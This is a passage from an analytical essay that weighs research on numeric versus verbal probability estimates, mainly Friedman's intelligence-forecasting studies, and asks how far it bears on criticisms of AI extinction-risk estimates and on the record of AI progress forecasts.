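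In a second study, 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk made political forecasts and rated each one on all three components. They gave the components identical ratings only 17 percent of the time, and the differences depended on the subject of the forecast. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win in 2016, for instance, they tended to say that they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. So even beginners can tell the components apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser did not test whether the ratings were right, for example by checking whether people kept the forecasts they had rated as unlikely to change.

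### What numbers do to the people who write them

The 2017 article's findings about analysts are less favorable to advocates of numbers than its findings about readers. Critics say that numbers are like a second language for many analysts, who make mistakes with them that they would not make with words. Friedman and colleagues again had three predictions: numbers make judgments less accurate, make analysts hedge to avoid blame, or make analysts too certain. They asked the National War College officials and another 1,561 people on Mechanical Turk to judge 35 statements, most of them factual, such as one about whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases.

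To score both groups the same way, the researchers replaced each phrase with an average of the numeric answers in its range, and rounded the numeric answers to the same averages. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used phrases. On Mechanical Turk the gap was 11 percent. Other ways of converting phrases into numbers shrank the gaps, to 6 and 4 percent at the lowest, but did not remove them. The people who used numbers were too certain. Officials' numeric answers were on average 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 for phrases, and this excess certainty accounted for the gap. This may be because someone who wants to leave a little doubt might write 95 percent, but when given a list of phrases would pick "very likely", which can mean as little as 80 percent.

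This is evidence for using words, of a kind the 2018 rounding study could not provide. But the scoring removed any fine distinctions made by the people who used numbers, so it captured the harm of using numbers but not the benefit of their precision.

Friedman and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the weakest assessors. Without the worst-scoring quarter of participants, the gap between number users and other participants falls to 5 percent among officials and 3 percent on Mechanical Turk. The gap is no longer significant among people who scored better than the median. They suspect that trained professionals would suffer less. However, if numbers make scores worse, number users will be overrepresented in the bottom quarter, and removing that quarter will shrink the gap even if numbers hurt everyone equally. Sorting people by a separate test taken beforehand would show whether numbers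 hurt weaker assessors more.

### Feedback works better than vagueness

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured officials' overconfidence on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments in courses at four military education programs. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time (57 in the article's results section). Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

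The officials did much worse than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. Friedman reports that events given a 95 percent chance in that project happened about 85 percent of the time, while the officials' 95-percent claims were true 62 percent of the time. But the officials were answering quickly and mostly about current facts, so the questions were not comparable. Finished intelligence may be different. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that they expressed too little certainty.

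Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a claim was true. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent rather than 100. He recommends that analysts weigh several possibilities at once instead of judging a single claim.

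Friedman concludes that officials show similar biases whether they express probabilities in words or numbers. This is right at the top of the scale, where claims they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time. At the bottom, they were more accurate with words. Claims they called "remote" were true 12 percent of the time, within the 0 to 14 percent range for that term on their scale, while claims they put at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of answers did not all come from the same surveys, but it fits the 2017 finding that people are less extreme in words than in numbers.

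Could rounding fix the overconfidence? Take an official whose 90-percent claims come true 58 percent of the time. The formula for the expected Brier score gives these results:

| What happens to the official's 90 percent | Probability used | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to seven equal bins | 92.9% | 0.365 |
| Left alone | 90% | 0.346 |
| Rounded to the official lexicon | 87.5% | 0.331 |
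| Rounded to three bins | 83.3% | 0.308 |
| Rounded to two bins | 75% | 0.273 |
| Recalibrated to the true frequency | 58% | 0.244 |

Seven equal bins make the score worse because they move the forecast further from the truth. The official lexicon recovers about 15 percent of the possible improvement, and three bins recover 37 percent. Two bins recover 72 percent, but they assign the same forecast to every claim above 50 percent. Recalibration recovers all of the improvement and can still rank more likely claims above less likely ones. It requires a record of what the official said and how often it came true, which is much easier to keep with numbers.

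Even very brief feedback helps. Friedman randomly chose 689 participants to read, before they began, that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not read this feedback, which took about two minutes. Greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. The trained group still did worse than someone answering 50 percent every time, and because each person took only one survey, the study could not test whether the effect lasts.

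The improvement from two minutes of training was about 6 percent, no larger than the smallest estimate of what officials gained by using phrases in 2017. The training has therefore not been shown to work as well as a list of phrases. But it reduces overconfidence without making readers guess what the analyst meant, and analysts can repeat it with their own results.

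## Does the finding answer the charge of false precision against AI risk estimates?

People who call AI risk estimates falsely precise may mean that someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 12 percent has no good reason to prefer 12 to 10 or 15. They may instead mean that the estimate has no sound basis, so no figure would be better than another. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this complaint about a figure of 15 percent. Researchers know something about how current models misbehave in the laboratory, but no model connects those findings to extinction. By contrast, models of the COVID pandemic used hospital data, and people could check them against actual deaths. Or critics may worry that officials will trust a number more than the same guess in words, because a number looks like the result of a calculation.

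Friedman's 2018 result answers the complaint that numeric estimates are too finely specified, at least for the kinds of questions he studied. His experiments on readers are relevant to the complaint that numbers give estimates undue authority, since numbers did not make people more supportive of risky action. But the scenarios used probabilities such as 35 and 65 percent, not small chances of enormous harm. Neither result shows that an AI risk estimate has a sound basis.

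Friedman does not appear to have applied his work to AI risk, and nobody seems to have cited the 2018 study to defend AI estimates. Defenders mostly rely on Sherman Kent's older point that people interpret words like "unlikely" very differently. Two critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, do cite Friedman. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they recommend his work with Zeckhauser on analytic confidence and argue that AI estimates do badly on two of its three components, the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. The third component, responsiveness to new information, complicates their case, but they do not apply it. They think little evidence could change anyone's estimate, which Friedman and Zeckhauser would consider a reason not to wait for more evidence.

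### Where numbers help

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Philip Tetlock, one of Friedman's co-authors on the 2018 study, helped organize it. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds.

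| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

All of these estimates fall in the lowest of seven equal bins, 0 to 14 percent. Using a single phrase for that bin would hide the thirtyfold difference between 0.38 and 12 percent. In a population of eight billion, those probabilities correspond to about 30 million and 960 million expected deaths. The official intelligence lexicon does a little better because it has separate phrases for 3 and 12 percent, but its lowest range starts at 1 percent, so it has no phrase for the superforecasters' median.

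Verbal estimates also cause trouble for people who warn of high risk. Suppose a researcher warns of "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Some listeners will hear "more likely than not", while others may hear 5 percent, which is high for a disaster of that size. If the researcher meant 50 percent, three years without a takeover would halve the odds of that view against a rival view that put the risk near zero, but if the researcher meant 5 percent, the odds would hardly change.

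Contradictions are also easier to spot when estimates are numeric. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day at 1 percent. She adds that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Her current estimate must then be at least 1 percent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure she gave. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if she had said "extremely unlikely", "very unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

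### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on AI risk estimates, because forecasters cannot justify the estimates to a skeptic. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

One way to justify a probability is to point to similar cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by about 20 percent depending on which drivers they count as similar. Finding similar cases is harder in geopolitics, but before 2015 a forecaster could at least have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

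Another way is to use a theory. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate what size of impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technology and governance, for which nobody has a comparable model.

The estimates therefore have to rest on judgment, and in the tournament the AI experts' 75th percentile estimate was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th. The written rationales contained little quantitative modeling, particularly about what would happen once powerful AI existed. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally killed everyone. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

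Justification matters to Narayanan and Kapoor because policies leave some people worse off. If a government stops companies from releasing open models, it owes those companies a reason that they could reasonably accept, and the fact that good forecasters estimated a 3 percent risk is not such a reason. The rounding study does not solve this problem, because it shows that certain people's fine distinctions carried information but does not explain where any particular number came from.

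Defenders of the forecasts reply that everyone in this debate is forecasting, whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. They also recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" without giving the range. They do use a number when they want to be clear. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent, they responded that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies roughly 0.015 percent.

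This reply is right that people who avoid numbers still have to make the judgment, but it does not give them a better basis for making it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a political principle, so no evidence about forecasting accuracy could overturn it.

Defenders of numeric estimates also value being able to see them change over time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, while newspapers and politicians used phrases like "distinct possibility". Russia invaded on February 24. AI risk estimates can change in the same way, but nobody will be able to check them against the outcome as soon, or at all if the outcome is extinction.

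### Can a track record vouch for a tiny probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimate of AI risk. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates every risk smaller than that. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion for the Brier score.

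The formula for the expected Brier penalty shows why. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and G says 1 percent, G's expected penalty rises by

(0.01 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.0001.

A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million overstates the risk ten thousandfold, but the expected Brier penalty is about the same as for saying 63 percent when the truth is 64. A rounding test based on Brier scores is therefore almost useless for judging precision near zero. Even if Friedman and colleagues had included many events this unlikely in their 2018 study, they would have learned little about whether "one in a million" was better than "1 percent".

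The trillion figure overstates the difficulty. It is so large mostly because F and G are scored on different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a chance below 1 percent. Something like 100,000 questions would then be enough, about 1,000 of them on such events. Checking calibration directly can take even fewer questions. If G assigns a 1 percent probability to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 percent were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none happened.

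Researchers can detect overestimates of rare events when they have hundreds of comparable cases. There are no comparable cases for AI extinction, and it would take about 30,000 of them to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero and is wrong takes an infinite penalty, so they think someone with a wide range of estimates will score best by reporting the high end. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the best report is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000 should say 5 percent. That is close to the high end, but it is also the right figure to act on, just as someone choosing blindly between two urns should average their odds. Selection is a stronger reason to suspect inflated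 estimates, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

Friedman's corrections do not apply to such small probabilities. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, he advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40 percent than to 10 percent. This advice suits the overconfidence he found in his surveys, but it would be absurd to apply it to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent.

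### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

If the trouble is ignorance, experts could report the ignorance itself. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests how. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three different numbers describe the chance of rolling a star:

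- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side in six definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability**, if the hidden sides are like the visible ones, is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, here 3/6. For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). The implied probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). The answers [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both imply a probability of 0.25, but the first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is mostly implausible, while the second has almost no evidence either way and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.997.

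The method can also show what two groups disagree about. In another study, skeptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the skeptics had much more confidence in the case against it. They would then disagree about how much anyone knows rather than about the evidence for catastrophe.

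But the 0.25 in the second triplet depends almost entirely on the formula's assumption that the unknown splits in the same proportion as the known, one part to three. An even split, which Lohn mentions in a footnote as the Bayesian reading of ignorance, gives a probability of 49.9 percent. For the die, an even split gives 5/12 instead of 1/3.

Combined expert estimates are just as sensitive to how the remaining certainty is assigned. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If the remainder is certainty of safety, a standard rule gives 4.2 percent. Lohn concedes that this variety of results is a serious shortcoming, and that experts' answers about the strength of evidence deserve the same skepticism as their probabilities.

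A Bayesian would say that a probability together with a statement of its resilience already covers most of this. Suppose you think each hidden side of the half-seen die has a one-third chance of being a star. You should then accept the same bets on it as on a die that you know has two stars and four blanks. But turning over one hidden side would move your probability from 33 percent to either 44 or 28, while looking again at the known die would change nothing. Your ignorance affects the value of looking further, but not which bets you should accept now. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about uncertainty in the inputs to such estimates, the author argued that a single figure hides information people could act on, while a critic doubted that a distribution of probabilities can be treated like a distribution of ordinary quantities. Both seem partly right, judging by the dice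 example.

The Bayesian cannot show that one-third was the right guess about the hidden sides, which is why Lohn wants the extra numbers. But he recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. The answers wouldn't settle policy. Lohn notes that great ignorance can produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive action, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see the same ignorance as a reason not to restrict AI.

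### Does the evidence pick out one number?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, argues that people who start with different estimates of AI risk will not converge as evidence comes in, as Bayesians usually hope. It calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because new observations of orbits push everyone toward the same figure. But another year without an AI catastrophe is about what both optimists and pessimists expected, so it doesn't change their estimates.

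Some evidence could even widen the gap between pessimists' and optimists' estimates. Suppose a new model finds many previously unknown security flaws. A pessimist takes this as a sign that capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them and raises their estimate of the risk, while an optimist lowers theirs because they expect the scare to bring regulation before more powerful systems arrive.

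The essay overstates its case when it says that a thousand years of safe AI would change nothing. If the risk were 3 percent every year, the chance of a century without a disaster would be only about 5 percent, so such a century would be strong evidence against that estimate. Only a pessimist who expected the danger to stay hidden until the end would have no reason to reconsider. For decisions in the next few years, though, the essay is close to right, because one year without a disaster lowers the odds that the 3 percent estimate is correct by only 3 percent.

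Its other argument is that many people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite stretch of history can prove that a loss is permanent. This is a real problem for that definition, but much less of one for the tournament's question about extinction by 2100.

As a remedy, the essay proposes that rival camps identify events that both think must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own, and agree in advance whether each event would raise or lower their estimates. Questions about these events with deadlines a few months away would resemble the ones Friedman and colleagues studied, where forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Researchers could then test how much precision such questions support.

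### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer checkable forecasts about AI to forecasts of extinction. People have already made many checkable ones, and some were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of that year. Forecasters expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, to be 40 percent, and it was 40.7. They expected 60 percent on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and the best score was 72.6. Their forecast for the hacking test Cybench was 20 points too low.

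A few forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, came with numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July.

Forecasts that looked further ahead mostly erred the other way. The writer Benjamin Todd sits on a forecasting panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to track AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions alongside those of experts, superforecasters and the public:

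| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

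Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Rounding would have done far less damage than this. Rounding Todd's 32 percent forecast of a test score to 30 would have moved it by two points, when it was already 62 points too low. The same is true of one of his probabilities. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that by the end of 2027 AI would solve an open math problem of the caliber of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years. If the result holds up, the Brier penalty for 7 percent is 0.93², or 0.86. Rounding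 to 5 or 10 percent would make it 0.90 or 0.81, whereas a forecast of 50 percent would make it 0.25. One surprise doesn't prove that 7 percent was unreasonable, but Todd himself calls it "woefully off", and the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve such a problem until about 2054.

Todd traces his misses largely to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Other forecasters may well have made the same mistake, so the misses should not count as many separate failures. It is also unclear how far they bear on forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, if they had to trust anyone, because trained forecasters have beaten specialists in other fields, but the experts have done better at forecasting AI progress. The superforecasters should now raise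 their 0.38 percent estimate if they based it on an expectation that powerful AI was far off. But faster progress is only weak evidence against the estimate if they were instead confident that people would keep control of powerful AI.

The digits are a small part of the problem. Rounding 0.38 percent to 0.4 changes the estimate by about 5 percent, while the AI experts' median is eight times as high. Replacing 0.38 percent with a phrase that covers everything from 0 to 14 percent distorts the estimate much more than rounding does, because a reader who takes the midpoint will think the risk is about 19 times what the forecaster meant.
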